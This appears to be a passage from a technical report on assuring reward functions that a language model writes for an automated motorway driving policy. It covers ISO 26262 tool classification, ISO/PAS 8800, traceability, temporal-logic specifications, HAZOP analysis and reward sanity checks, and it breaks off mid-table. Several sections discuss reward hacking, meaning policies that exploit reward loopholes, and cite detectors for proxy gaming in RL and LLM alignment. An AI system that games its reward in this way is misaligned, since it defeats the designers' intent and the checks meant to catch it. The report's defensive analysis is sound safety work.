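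The TD rating depends on the checks that follow. Suppose under weak checks, the developers confirm the reward code runs and then test the trained policy on 50 simulated trips on dry roads. Under strong checks, an engineer who did not write the prompt first calculates the expected reward by hand for a set of situations. The team then tests the policy on 300,000 simulated trips, a third of them on wet roads behind vehicles that brake hard. The percentages below are the chance that the tests miss the fault because no trip ends in a collision.

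| Constructed fault | Weak checks | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|
| Collision adds 100 instead of subtracting it | Found during testing | Found before training |
| Policy collides on 1 trip in 100 | Missed: 60% | Missed: almost 0% |
| Policy collides on 1 trip in 1,000 | Missed: 95% | Missed: almost 0% |
| Policy collides on 1 trip in 100,000 | Missed: 99.95% | Missed: 5% |
| No longer gap on wet roads | Missed: no wet trips | Found if the simulator reproduces wet braking |

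A wrong sign on the collision penalty is the easiest fault to find, because the best policy would then drive 359 clean steps and crash on the last one for a return of 459. The dangerous faults are the plausible ones, which weak checks would usually miss, so with weak checks the rating is TD3 and the language model is classified as TCL3. With strong checks, the team can argue for TD1 and TCL1. But even after running 3,000 trips, it would have a 5% chance of missing a policy that collides on 1 trip in 1,000, so TD2 and TCL2 are more realistic.

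Analog Devices gives no figure for "high" confidence. One collision in 100,000 trips is one per million kilometres, and the team's acceptance criterion under ISO 21448 determines whether the tests have to detect a rate that low. The argument for TD1 also depends on the checks being independent of the model, unlike in LEARN-Opt, where the same model can write both the reward and the test criteria. The simulator and the training software need their own tool classifications because the argument relies on them.

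Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, classified a language-model tool that NVIDIA uses to review software requirements for its vehicle operating system. They rated it TI2 and TD1 and expected a TCL1 assessment. They divided the tool into eight processing phases, separated the predictable ones from those dominated by language models, and analysed how an error in each could spread. A safety team could divide the reward loop in the same way, from assembling the prompt to selecting the winning candidate.

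But NVIDIA's tool only comments on requirements that people have written. It cannot edit them, and Di Miscio and Saracino say nobody may use it as the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate. They want AI generators introduced only after AI review "becomes boringly reliable". A model that writes a reward function is a generator, so their classification supports the method of analysis more than TCL1 for the motorway reward.

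### Qualifying a hosted model

A team that classifies the language model as TCL2 or TCL3 has to qualify it. The usual routes are a history of successful use, validation of the tool, and evidence that its maker developed it to a safety standard. All three work poorly for a hosted model because it runs on the provider's servers and the provider can change or withdraw it.

To rely on past use, the team documents the tool's record in safety projects and shows that the current version has no known unresolved safety-relevant bugs, as *Tools, Integration, and ISO 26262 Ecosystem* describes. This evidence applies only to that version, so the team largely has to gather it again when the hosted model is updated. Even if the model doesn't change, a good record on lane-keeping rewards is little evidence that it can write good rewards for merging in dense traffic, because its output depends heavily on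 the prompt.

Validation normally means running the tool on inputs for which the engineers know the correct output, but fast, safe and smooth driving has no single correct reward. The team can still validate narrower properties, such as whether the collision term is always negative. If 100 runs of the same prompt produce no sign error, the true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that prompt and model version, and the test does not validate the size of the penalty.

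The third route requires the tool maker's requirements, reviews and test records. The provider of a general-purpose language model develops it without a specification for driving rewards, and a car manufacturer will rarely have access to the provider's development records.

Running a downloadable model on the manufacturer's own computers would keep the version fixed, and suitable settings can make its output repeatable. This would solve only part of the problem, because the model can still produce the same bad penalty each time.

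Checking the reward function is usually more worthwhile than qualifying the model that wrote it. A compiler produces far more machine code than anyone could inspect, so it makes sense to qualify the compiler. The motorway reward is only ten lines long, and the model that wrote it is enormous. The team should therefore aim for TCL1 through strong checks, and keep the generation record in case it later has to trace a fault. The ten lines are easy to read, but it is hard to predict what policy they will produce in training, so most of the checking work goes into testing the policy.

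### What ISO/PAS 8800 offers and omits

ISO/PAS 8800 helps the team more with the trained policy than with the reward function. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. It applies to safety-related systems with AI technology in series-production road vehicles, and gives the trained model as an example of an AI element. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Its clauses cover assurance arguments, safety requirements, data, verification and validation, safety analysis and operation, including the re-approval of a retrained model. An annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning.

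A project first has to decide which parts remain under ISO 26262 alone, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains in a case study on estimating a battery's charge. In the motorway car, the conventional brake controller would remain under ISO 26262 alone, and the policy would come under both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

The team must supply its own hazard analysis, which ISO places outside the document, as part of the work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises the document for also assuming that somebody has already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into measurable performance requirements for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under limited conditions and can hand control back to a human. The motorway policy has the same difficulty.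 An engineer cannot work out how large a gap the policy must keep in rain from a limit on collisions per million kilometres alone.

The document contains little specifically for reinforcement learning. It is not restricted to particular AI methods, so the policy is within its scope, but its clause on refined safety requirements is headed "Deriving AI safety requirements on supervised machine learning". The headings in ISO's earlier draft also include an argument pattern for supervised learning and training measures such as hyperparameter tuning and data augmentation, but nothing on rewards. A team with a reinforcement-learned policy would have to work out its own equivalent of the supervised-learning clause and explain it to the assessor.

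The ISO document gives even less guidance on the language model. Its scope statement says that it "does not provide specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods". The scope also excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, although a developer may use the document as a reference for them where no other guidance exists.

This is compatible with Clause 15, which covers confidence in AI development frameworks and in tools that support the AI safety life cycle. *Tool Qualification for High-Risk AI Applications*, from Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, likewise links ISO/PAS 8800 to tool confidence under ISO 26262. Clause 15 applies to the framework that trains the policy because that framework is a tool for building AI. The language model is a tool that itself uses AI, and ISO offers no specific guidance on this property. The argument for the language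 model therefore has to rely mainly on the classification under Part 8 of ISO 26262.

### Usage levels and standards in preparation

The classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469 does include the language model. The report applies across industries and sorts AI by where and how a project uses it. The definitions below come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition, and the examples are invented. The last column shows which levels ISO links to the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800.

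| Usage level | Use of AI | Motorway example | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | Driving policy | Yes |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | Network that diagnoses a dirty radar | Yes |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | Language model that writes the reward | No |
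| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | Language model that helps to write the radar diagnosis | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, with indirect influence on it | Route planner that avoids difficult junctions | Yes |
| D | Outside the safety function, isolated from it | Voice assistant on a separate computer | No |

The language model belongs at B1 because the policy it helps to create makes decisions automatically. The ISO/PAS 8800 list omits Level B, which is consistent with the exclusion in that document's scope.

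For level B1, the guidance depends on a second scale, the technology class. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. For Class II, developers can fill the gaps in those standards with additional methods, but no known set of methods reduces the risk enough for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III. The team could argue for Class II because it can read the reward code and test the resulting policy. A strict assessor could reply that the class describes the AI technology, not its output, and put the language model in Class III. The team's argument for the policy should therefore not depend on a Class II classification.

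Firmer rules for level B may come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in preparation with the same title as the report. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, the requirements in Part 1 will extend to the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". The project for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* dates from May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains application examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A team can use the stated scope as a sign of where the rules are heading, but it cannot claim conformity with a draft.

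ISO/PAS 8800 is also changing. On 3 March 2026, ISO received a proposal for a full international standard. On 16 March, it abandoned a separate proposal for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have contained general requirements. On 7 October, it registered two projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* for definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* for general requirements. Later parts are to add detail for specific methods such as machine learning.

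The abandoned proposal repeated the sentence that excludes specific guidance for tools that use AI, but the scope of the new Part 2 omits it. Part 2 could therefore include such guidance, although its scope still concerns AI in the vehicle and includes no commitment to cover development tools. Project pages from DIN, the German standards body, show that work began on 2 June 2026 on two supporting technical reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

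The tool classification comes from the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. In its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), the consultancy Omnex expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028 and lists machine learning validation among the gaps the committees still have to address.

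## Tracing reward terms to safety requirements

If the safety requirements stay outside the reward specification, the team has to show how the two are connected. Engineers do this with traceability, which means recording links from each requirement back to the hazard behind it and forward to the design and tests. These links are weaker for a reward function than for ordinary code because training comes between the reward and the behaviour.

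### Two-way traceability

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires three references for every safety requirement (quoted in Chonnad, Litovtchenko and Bhardwaj, *Traceability Of Functional Safety Requirements In Automotive IP And SoCs*). Each requirement must refer to its source at the next higher level, to the requirements derived from it "or to its realization in the design", and to the verification specification, which sets out how engineers will check it.

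A design element with no link upwards is an orphan, meaning that nobody has recorded why it exists. A requirement may also be missing from the design or the tests if it has no link downwards. NASA's software handbook gives both problems as reasons for tracing in two directions, and adds that doing so helps to ensure "that only what is required is developed".

NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes the documentation process for code written in Ada and SPARK, two programming languages for critical software. An ordinary requirement has a unique ID, links to its source in the architecture and to a document explaining how the design satisfies it, and links from the tests that check it. A reviewer also checks whether the requirement is necessary. If a tool has mathematically proved that the code meets a requirement, the process omits the links to the design and the tests because the proof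 makes them redundant. Nobody has such a proof for the motorway policy, so its team needs all of the links.

### The chain for a learned policy

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) offers the closest published model for this kind of tracing. It adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing the safety of machine learning, to reinforcement learning. In the adapted method, a team assigns system safety requirements to the learned component and restates them for the engineers who will train it. The team then writes a training plan and an internal test plan, and an independent team writes the verification plan. Training produces a model and a development log, and verification produces results and its own log.

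Imrie and colleagues use the running example of a small delivery vehicle that has to cross an area with unsafe zones. A hazard analysis found that about 20 time steps inside the zones could endanger the goods, so one requirement sets a limit of 20. No single step breaks this requirement by itself, so they judge behaviour over sequences of steps. They also mark the requirements that conflict with reaching the destination, since training will have to trade these against progress. Engineers can penalise violations of these requirements in the reward or treat them as a separate cost with its own limit.

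For the constructed motorway policy, one complete chain would be:

1. Hazard: the car runs into a vehicle ahead that brakes hard.
2. Safety goal: the vehicle shall not fail to brake for slower traffic (ASIL D).
3. Requirement on the policy: keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, which the team has set at a gap of two seconds on wet roads.
4. Reward terms and weights: −1 per step at a gap under one second, and −1,000 for a collision.
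5. Training run: run 12, with the second draft of the reward, a recorded random seed and a recorded simulator version.
6. Policy version: 2.3, identified by a checksum of the network's weights.
7. Test result: the gaps and collisions of version 2.3 in the wet-road scenarios.

Doing this for every requirement and every term gives the following constructed table.

| Safety requirement | Reward term | Finding |
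|---|---|---|
| Keep enough distance to stop | Time gap, collision | Linked, but the gap term ignores wet roads |
| Do not change into an occupied lane | Collision, lane change | Linked loosely, because safe lane changes cost 0.2 too |
| Give room to a vehicle stopped on the hard shoulder | None | Requirement without a term |
| None | Distance from lane centre | Term without a requirement |
| None | Speed divided by the limit | Serves the journey, not safety |

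A requirement to stay in the lane does not justify the lane-centring term, because the term penalises cars that meet the requirement. A car that drives 0.3 metres off centre is still well inside its lane, but it loses 54 points over a 360-step trip. The team can delete the term, find a hazard that justifies it, or record it as a training aid. Recording it as a training aid is honest, but the term would stay in the reward and could work against real requirements.

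### Where the links weaken

The missing term for stopped vehicles is not automatically a fault, since the collision penalty might teach the policy to move over anyway. Whether it does depends on the other weights. Suppose that moving over and back costs 4.4 points, as in the earlier example with merging traffic, and that the stopped vehicle is halfway along the trip. A collision there costs the penalty plus about 180 points of lost progress. Making room then pays only if it prevents a collision often enough:

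| Constructed reward | Making room pays if it prevents a collision in more than |
|---|---|
| First draft (penalty 100) | 1 pass in 64 |
| Second draft (penalty 1,000) | 1 pass in 270 |
| Second draft without the lane-centring term | 1 pass in 2,950 |

The real risk of passing a stopped vehicle is far below 1 in 270, so the second draft teaches the policy to stay where it is. Deleting the lane-centring term would help more than the tenfold increase in the collision penalty did. Neither term has a trace link to this requirement, so a table that links each term to its own requirement misses much of what determines the behaviour.

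An experiment on the highway-env simulator shows the same effect in training. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, trained policies to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right-hand lane. They varied the rewards and penalties and tested each policy on 100 drives after every 100,000 training steps. Changing the penalty for staying out of the right-hand lane changed how often the car met the lane requirement, although the requirement itself stayed the same.

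A trace link from a safety requirement to a reward term is weaker evidence that the requirement is met than a link to code. If a function in a conventional program limits the speed to 100 km/h, a reviewer can check that every speed command passes through it. A reward term only makes some behaviour more likely during training and does not forbid anything. No part of the finished network corresponds to it.

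The effects of a change are also harder to contain. In conventional software, engineers follow the trace links from an edited function to the tests they have to repeat. Changing 100 to 1,000 is a one-line edit, but it requires a new training run, and the resulting network may behave differently from the old one in any situation. All the old test results apply only to the old policy version, including those for requirements that the edited term was never meant to serve.

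The team should therefore run the main chain from the requirement to the policy version and its test results, and attach the reward terms as a side branch, labelled, for example, "intended to encourage". To test whether a term has the intended effect, engineers can train several policies with it and several without it, and compare how well they meet the requirement. This takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with the terms that address the most serious hazards.

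In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) suggest a useful form for links between reward terms and safety requirements. Users of their framework, SAFE-RL, answer 17 questions about a learned system and give evidence for each answer. They chose this format because they worry that a conventional safety case can reinforce bias by affirming claims. Two of the paper's co-authors and one outside expert tried the framework on drones and ground vehicles. One of the three answered a question about detecting unfamiliar situations with "I don't have a complete answer for this". A trace table with a column for incomplete answers would be more informative than one with a link in every cell. The trial was too small to show that the questions make a system safer.

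### The generation record

The trace table shows that a term is missing, and the generation record can show why. Each item in it allows a different check.

| Item in the record | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements, with version and date | Whether people wrote them before the prompt |
| Complete prompt, with the variable list and any simulator code | Whether the model could have written a term for each requirement |
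| Model name, exact version and provider | Whether this is the tool that the team classified |
| Settings, including the one for randomness and any seed | Whether a repeat would use the same conditions |
| Every candidate, including the rejected ones | How many attempts came before the winner, and whether a rejected one covered a missing requirement |
| Scores, selection rule and feedback to the model | Whether safety or speed decided the selection, and which test scenarios influenced the reward |
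| Human edits, with names, dates and reasons | Who changed a weight, and for which requirement |

In the constructed project, none of the five variables on the list describes a vehicle stopped on the hard shoulder, so no candidate could have rewarded giving one room, no matter how many candidates were generated.

The model raised the penalty in response to the first policy's collision rate. The scenarios used to measure that rate have now influenced the design, so the team needs new ones for its final tests.

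The generation record ends when training starts. After that, the development log has to record the reward specification, the training scenarios, the simulator version, the algorithm's settings, the seeds and the checksum of the resulting network. Without the checksum, an assessor cannot tell whether the reviewed reward produced the policy in the car. ISO/PAS 8800 lists traceability and verifiability among nine safety properties of data, according to a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Applying them to the generation record is a natural analogy.

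Language models often explain their code, and developers will want to keep the explanations. But these explanations are not evidence of why the model wrote a term, because they are generated text too. An explanation might state that lane centring was added "to prevent side collisions", when the model may have added it because so many published driving rewards contain such a term. An explanation can also be wrong about the code itself. In REvolve, a comment about penalising collisions heavily stood above a penalty that later lines cut to 1.

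The team can get better evidence by running the prompt 100 times with the word "safe" and 100 times without it. If lane centring appears in about 90 candidates in each set, a concern for safety probably did not produce it. Even that result would only explain where the term came from. The model's explanation is still useful in the review because it gives the reviewer a specific statement to test.

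### Reproducing the reward, the training and the behaviour

An assessor may ask whether the team can reproduce its result, and the question has three different meanings.

Reproducing the reward text means generating the same ten lines from the same prompt. This may be impossible with a hosted model, for the same reasons that such models are hard to qualify. It also matters least, because the team has stored the text and the car's safety does not depend on whether the model would write it again. A successful repeat mainly confirms that the record is accurate.

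If retraining with the stored reward, settings and seed produced the same network, this would confirm that the policy came from the reviewed reward. Retraining can produce a different network even when the policy did come from that reward, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and the tiny differences grow over millions of steps. The team then has to rely on its logs and checksums.

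Reproducing the behaviour means training again with new seeds and getting policies that still meet the requirements. A reward can fail this test even when its text is unchanged. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues used the same reward to train ten policies to balance a pole on a cart while moving first to one region and then to another. Some scored only about 800 because they stopped at the first region, where they could keep collecting a smaller reward. After the researchers added a rule that ended the episode if the cart lingered there, all ten policies reached about 3,000. An assessor who looked only at the points for each region would have missed the cause, which was in the conditions that end an episode.

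Behaviour is the most important of the three for the safety case. But a manufacturer sells one particular network, which may be unsafe even if nine others trained the same way behave well. Repeated training supports the claim that the development process is reliable, while tests of the released network support the claim that the car is safe.

### A formal layer between requirement and reward

Much of the weakness in the chain comes from the jump between a sentence in English and a number of points. Some researchers put a formal specification in between. A common choice is signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities such as speed or distance may change over time. The wet-road requirement could become

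□ (wet ∧ gap < 2 → ◇[0,5] gap ≥ 2)

where □ means "always" and ◇[0,5] means "at some point in the next five seconds". If the gap on a wet road falls below two seconds, it must be back at two seconds within five. The five seconds allow for other cars that cut in. The English sentence did not mention them, so writing the formula forces the team to make a decision that it might otherwise leave to the reward.

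The logic also defines robustness, the margin by which a drive meets or misses a formula. Suppose a simpler rule requires the gap to always be at least two seconds, and a drive gives four readings of 2.6, 2.1, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. The robustness of an "always" rule is the worst margin, here −0.3 seconds, so the drive breaks the rule. The drive still satisfies the longer formula because the gap recovers a second later. Whichever rule applies, the constructed reward subtracts nothing, because every reading is above one second.

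An ordinary reward function scores each step separately, so it cannot express a limit such as 20 steps in an unsafe zone unless the state includes a counter. A reward machine can express such a limit using a set of states, a starting state, rules for moving between states when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues used temporal-logic formulas to define the events. One event in their motorway task is being too close to a car in front for ten steps in a row.

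Short formulas, covering up to ten steps, controlled the reward, and longer ones, covering 100 steps, tested the finished policy. This separation fits the trace chain well because a requirement then has one formula for training and another for testing, and a reviewer can compare them.

In their method, the policy receives the state of the reward machine as an input, so the vehicle would have to track that state while driving. Part of the reward design would then run in the vehicle, and the team would have to treat it as safety-related software.

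Formulas can be wrong too. In Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' table of driving behaviours, one formula describes a car that has not driven fast for ten steps, but the explanation beside it is "safe for 10 steps". This is probably a slip, and it is easy to spot because the formula is short. A similar slip in a requirement could introduce the same error into both training and testing.

### Checking a reward automaton before training

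Engineers can also check a formal reward before training a policy. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) built a reward automaton, which is similar to a reward machine, that ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort. In normal driving, all three rewards grow at the same rate. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety reward falls and the other two stop growing, so the car cannot offset the loss by making progress. Two other states reduce the progress reward or the comfort reward.

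Gu then used UPPAAL, a model checker, to test the design. A model checker explores every state that a simplified model can reach, and it returns a counterexample if a property fails. The queries covered four properties:

- Whenever the car is too close to an obstacle, the automaton is in the state that reduces the safety reward.
- Whenever the car is safe but moving away from its goal, the automaton is in the state that reduces the progress reward.
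- Whenever the car is safe and making progress but accelerates or turns too hard, the automaton is in the state that reduces the comfort reward.
- While the car is too close, the weighted total of the three rewards is zero or less.

The last query tests whether other rewards can compensate for danger. It found a mistake in Gu's early weights, which broke the intended order by letting accumulated progress outweigh the penalty for unsafe situations. The queries took less than 20 seconds, much less time than training a driving policy and discovering the mistake in its behaviour.

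The automaton also sped up learning. With no other safeguard, training took 20 episodes (15 seconds) with the automaton and 500 episodes (311 seconds) with an ordinary reward function. The advantage almost disappeared when Gu added a safety shield, which restricts learning to actions that an exhaustive search has found safe.

A passed query proves a property of the reward in the model, but it is easy to infer too much from it. A simple version of the last query for the constructed motorway reward requires every trip that ends in a collision to have a total reward of zero or less. The first draft fails because a collision after 300 clean steps still leaves 200 points. The second draft passes because even a collision on the last step gives −641. Yet under the second draft, a policy that collides on 1 trip in 1,000 still scores a higher average than one that never collides. The query misses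 this because it checks trips individually, while training maximises the average over many.

The set of queries can also have gaps. In Gu's automaton, a collision divides the safety reward by a large number such as 100. This penalizes the collision only if the reward is positive, so if the reward has already fallen to −50, the collision raises it to −0.5. None of the four properties directly requires a collision to lower the reward.

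The model is another limit. When Gu rounded positions to one decimal place and made the sensor readings less frequent, the shielded car came closer to obstacles than the safety threshold allowed. The exhaustive search was correct for the model, but the model did not include what happened between readings. The experiments covered one left turn at a junction, with other vehicles on fixed paths. Search time grows exponentially with the length of the drive, so a 360-step motorway trip in dense traffic would need a much coarser model or have to be divided into short manoeuvres.

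### Formal rules from language models

Language models can now help write the formal layer. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists TR2MTL, a 2024 framework in which a language model translates traffic rules into temporal logic. *RM-VLM* (2026) turns task descriptions in ordinary language into reward machines tied to images, and cites ARM-FM, an earlier system that also uses large pretrained models to automate reward machines. On the formal side, *About Time* (2025) adds timing to reward machines, and *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on existing formal versions of motorway and junction rules.

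A safety team can review a generated formula more easily than a generated reward, because the formula can be judged correct or incorrect against the requirement, while a reward weight of 0.5 can't. This advantage shrinks if software converts the formula into a reward machine automatically. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues note that this conversion typically produces large automata, which can obscure the meaning of the original task. The advantage disappears if the same model writes both the formula and the reward, since one misreading of the requirement could then affect both.

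Ranking the rules would avoid weights altogether. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this idea to planning. In a lexicographic order, a lower rule counts only when two options are equal on every higher rule. The constructed policy that never collides would then rank above the one that collides on 1 trip in 1,000, however uncomfortable its ride. In training, measured collision rates are almost never exactly equal, so the team has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. That tolerance partly determines the trade-off between rules, as the weights did before.

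The motorway project could make modest use of the formal layer. People would write and approve the formulas, the language model would write the reward, and a program would search recorded drives for pairs in which the drive that breaks a formula earns the higher return. It would soon find such a pair in the constructed example, where a trip on a wet road with a constant gap of 1.5 seconds returns 360 and a trip with a safe gap and one lane change returns 359.8.

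## Analysing the hazards of each reward term

The motorway reward gives a higher score to a trip with a dangerously short gap on a wet road than to a trip with a safe gap and one lane change. A safety team can look for such faults in three passes. It applies guide words to each reward term, checks the arithmetic of the whole reward function, and then analyses the trained policy in operation. The first two passes need only the reward specification, so the team can finish them before paying for a training run.

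### Guide words

The guide-word method comes from the chemical industry, where engineers call it a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes its four steps. Experts form a team, divide the system into elements, combine each element's attributes with guide words such as "no" or "more" to imagine deviations from the design, and look for each deviation's hazards, causes and remedies.

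Qi and colleagues extended the method to machine-learning development, including the choice of hyperparameters. They call a deviation at that stage a latent hazard because it cannot hurt anybody until it reaches the working system. A badly chosen reward term fits this description, although their case study covers an underwater vehicle's perception software and does not include a reward function.

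Four of the guide words below (missing, too much, too little and reversed) correspond to "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" in IEC 61882, the international standard for HAZOP. The other two, wrong context and gameable, are additions for reward functions. A term is gameable if the policy can earn its points, or avoid its penalty, without driving as the designer intended. The entries are constructed examples of the behaviour each deviation could produce in the motorway car.

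| Guide word | Speed | Lane centring | Time gap | Lane change | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Stops in a live lane | Straddles two lanes | Follows at half a second | Weaves through traffic | Avoids crashes only to keep earning points |
| Too much | Cuts in and tailgates | Does not move away from a stopped vehicle | Brakes sharply when a car cuts in | Stays too long in a lane that is ending | Refuses to merge |
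| Too little | Crawls in fast traffic | Drifts towards the next lane | Tailgates | Changes lane for tiny gains | Trades crashes for progress |
| Reversed | Stops, whatever the traffic | Drives along the lane edge | Tailgates whenever it can | Changes lane continually | Crashes just before the destination |
| Wrong context | Keeps to the limit in fog | Holds the centre of a closed lane | Keeps one second on a wet road | Brakes when it should swerve | Treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike |
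| Gameable | Circles through a junction to collect points | Centres itself in whichever lane is nearest | Holds a gap of 1.01 seconds | Hovers on the line so that no change begins | Avoids its own crash by forcing another car off the road |

Most of the reversed entries would show up in the first simulated drives. The wrong-context and gameable entries deserve more time because in those cases the code works as written.

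Lane centring is a harmless-looking term that creates two hazards. It discourages the policy from making room for a vehicle on the hard shoulder, and it penalises the motorway car for stopping there itself. A car with a flat tyre that waits 3.5 metres from the centre of the nearest lane loses 1.75 points per second, and nothing in the reward specification ends the episode. After 58 seconds the car has lost more points than it would for a crash under the first draft, and after nine and a half minutes it has lost more than it would for a crash under the second. If the training scenarios include breakdowns, the policy may learn not to pull over. Ending the episode at a safe stop would remove the problem.

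Overtaking shows why the team has to analyse the whole specification. The policy receives 0.8 per step behind a car travelling at 80 km/h and 1 per step at the speed limit. Overtaking therefore gains it 0.2 per second. It loses 0.4 for the two lane changes, which it recovers in two seconds, so the penalty meant to prevent needless lane changes would hardly deter them.

That sum is correct if episodes end after a fixed time, and approximately correct if the discount factor is somewhat below 1. In the constructed specification, however, the trip ends after 10 km and the discount factor is 1. The car then earns 36 points per kilometre at any speed, so overtaking only loses it 0.4 points. The hazard is instead that the car crawls in fast traffic, because it gets no extra reward for driving faster. If an engineer later lowers the discount factor to 0.99 to make training easier, the car gains an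 incentive to weave even though the reward code has not changed.

The table's quality depends on the analysts who fill it in. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) points out that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field, and that the number of combinations grows very quickly if the analysts go into too much detail. Thirty cells are manageable, but they cover only one term at a time. Pairs of terms would need many more cells and are better analysed with arithmetic.

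### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw, while failing any of the other four is a warning that should be investigated. The results below are for the second draft of the constructed motorway reward.

| Check | Second draft of the motorway reward |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the reward steer behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, without a guarantee that this is harmless? | Flaw: lane centring, time gap and lane change all do |
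| 2. Does it rank two drives differently from people? | Correct for a crash against staying parked, wrong for the wet-road trips |
| 3. Does it accept more risk than people would? | Flaw: see the calculation below |
| 4. Does the trained policy exploit a loophole? | Unknown before training, but the wait on the hard shoulder is a candidate |
| 5. Are outcomes missing? | Warning: nothing covers comfort, traffic law or harm to others without a collision |
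| 6. Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Passed, although two terms respond to the risk of a rear-end crash |
| 7. Did the designer tune the reward by trial and error? | Warning: the penalty rose after a test of the policy |
| 8. Is the description of the training problem incomplete? | Passed, if the team keeps the full reward specification |

The first check concerns reward shaping, which means supplementing the reward for what the designer wants with extra rewards that guide learning. Shaping is attractive in driving because the main outcome, a safe arrival, comes only at the end. However, it can speed up training while making the best policy under the new formula worse, and the designer may notice only the faster training. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged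 using it.

Some forms of shaping provably leave the set of best policies unchanged. The best known gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from s to the next state s′. Take a potential of −0.5 per metre from the lane centre and a discount factor of 1. Moving out by one metre costs 0.5, staying there costs nothing, and moving back returns the 0.5. The constructed policy that makes room for merging traffic would lose nothing for its eight steps away from the centre, where the original term charges 4 points. This also means that the term no longer rewards accurate lane keeping in the long run. If the team wants that for safety reasons, it needs a separate term for an outcome, such as leaving the lane.

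The fourth check is for what researchers usually call reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high return through behaviour the designer did not want. Knox and colleagues prefer the word "loophole", because the policy has correctly optimised a flawed formula. Their test is to take a recorded drive with the unwanted behaviour, edit it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compare the two returns. If the original drive scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole.

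"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reports no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers it reviewed, perhaps because the designers had already removed them through tuning. All eight research groups that described their design process had used trial and error. A reward tuned to one training algorithm, one training length and one set of roads may have unknown effects elsewhere. A language model's generation loop is the same process with more trials, so practically every reward it produces will show the paper's seventh warning sign, trial-and-error design. Researchers do reuse such rewards. Huang and colleagues took the best reward function from REvolve, developed in the AirSim simulator, as a baseline for their experiments in CARLA.

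Part of the checking can be automated. The filter that Ma and colleagues used to discard candidates in effect runs the second check on pairs of drives that a model had already judged. For loopholes, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports on six detectors developed from 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. They caught 81.7% of reward hacking cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. Such detectors would help a team decide which drives to watch first, but a safety case could not rely on them because they missed almost one case in five. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) calls for careful automatic vetting where language models generate rewards without human supervision.

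### How much risk the reward accepts

The second and third checks need only a pocket calculator. They compare a trip that succeeds, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a trip where the car stays parked. Almost everyone would rank success first and the crash last.

In the constructed example, a successful trip returns 360 and staying parked returns 0. A car that crashes halfway earns 180 points before the penalty. The first draft sets the penalty at 100, so the crash returns 180 − 100 = +80, and the formula ranks a guaranteed crash above staying parked. The second draft raises the penalty to 1,000, so the crash returns 180 − 1,000 = −820 and ranks below staying parked.

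The right order still leaves open how many crashes the formula accepts in exchange for successful trips. To measure this, Knox and colleagues borrow a device from utility theory. They look for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

With a collision penalty of P, the constructed example gives

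0 = 360p + (1 − p)(180 − P)

and therefore

p / (1 − p) = (P − 180) / 360

The left side is the number of successful trips per crash. Each crash also involves half a trip of driving, and a trip is 10 km long, so the distance driven per crash at the point of indifference is

10 × [(P − 180) / 360 + 0.5] = P / 36 kilometres

The car earns 36 points per kilometre, so a penalty of P cancels the earnings from P/36 kilometres. For the second draft, p is about 0.69. Driving scores better than parking even if three trips in ten end in a crash.

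| Collision penalty | Return of a halfway crash | Distance per crash at which driving and parking score the same |
|---|---|---|
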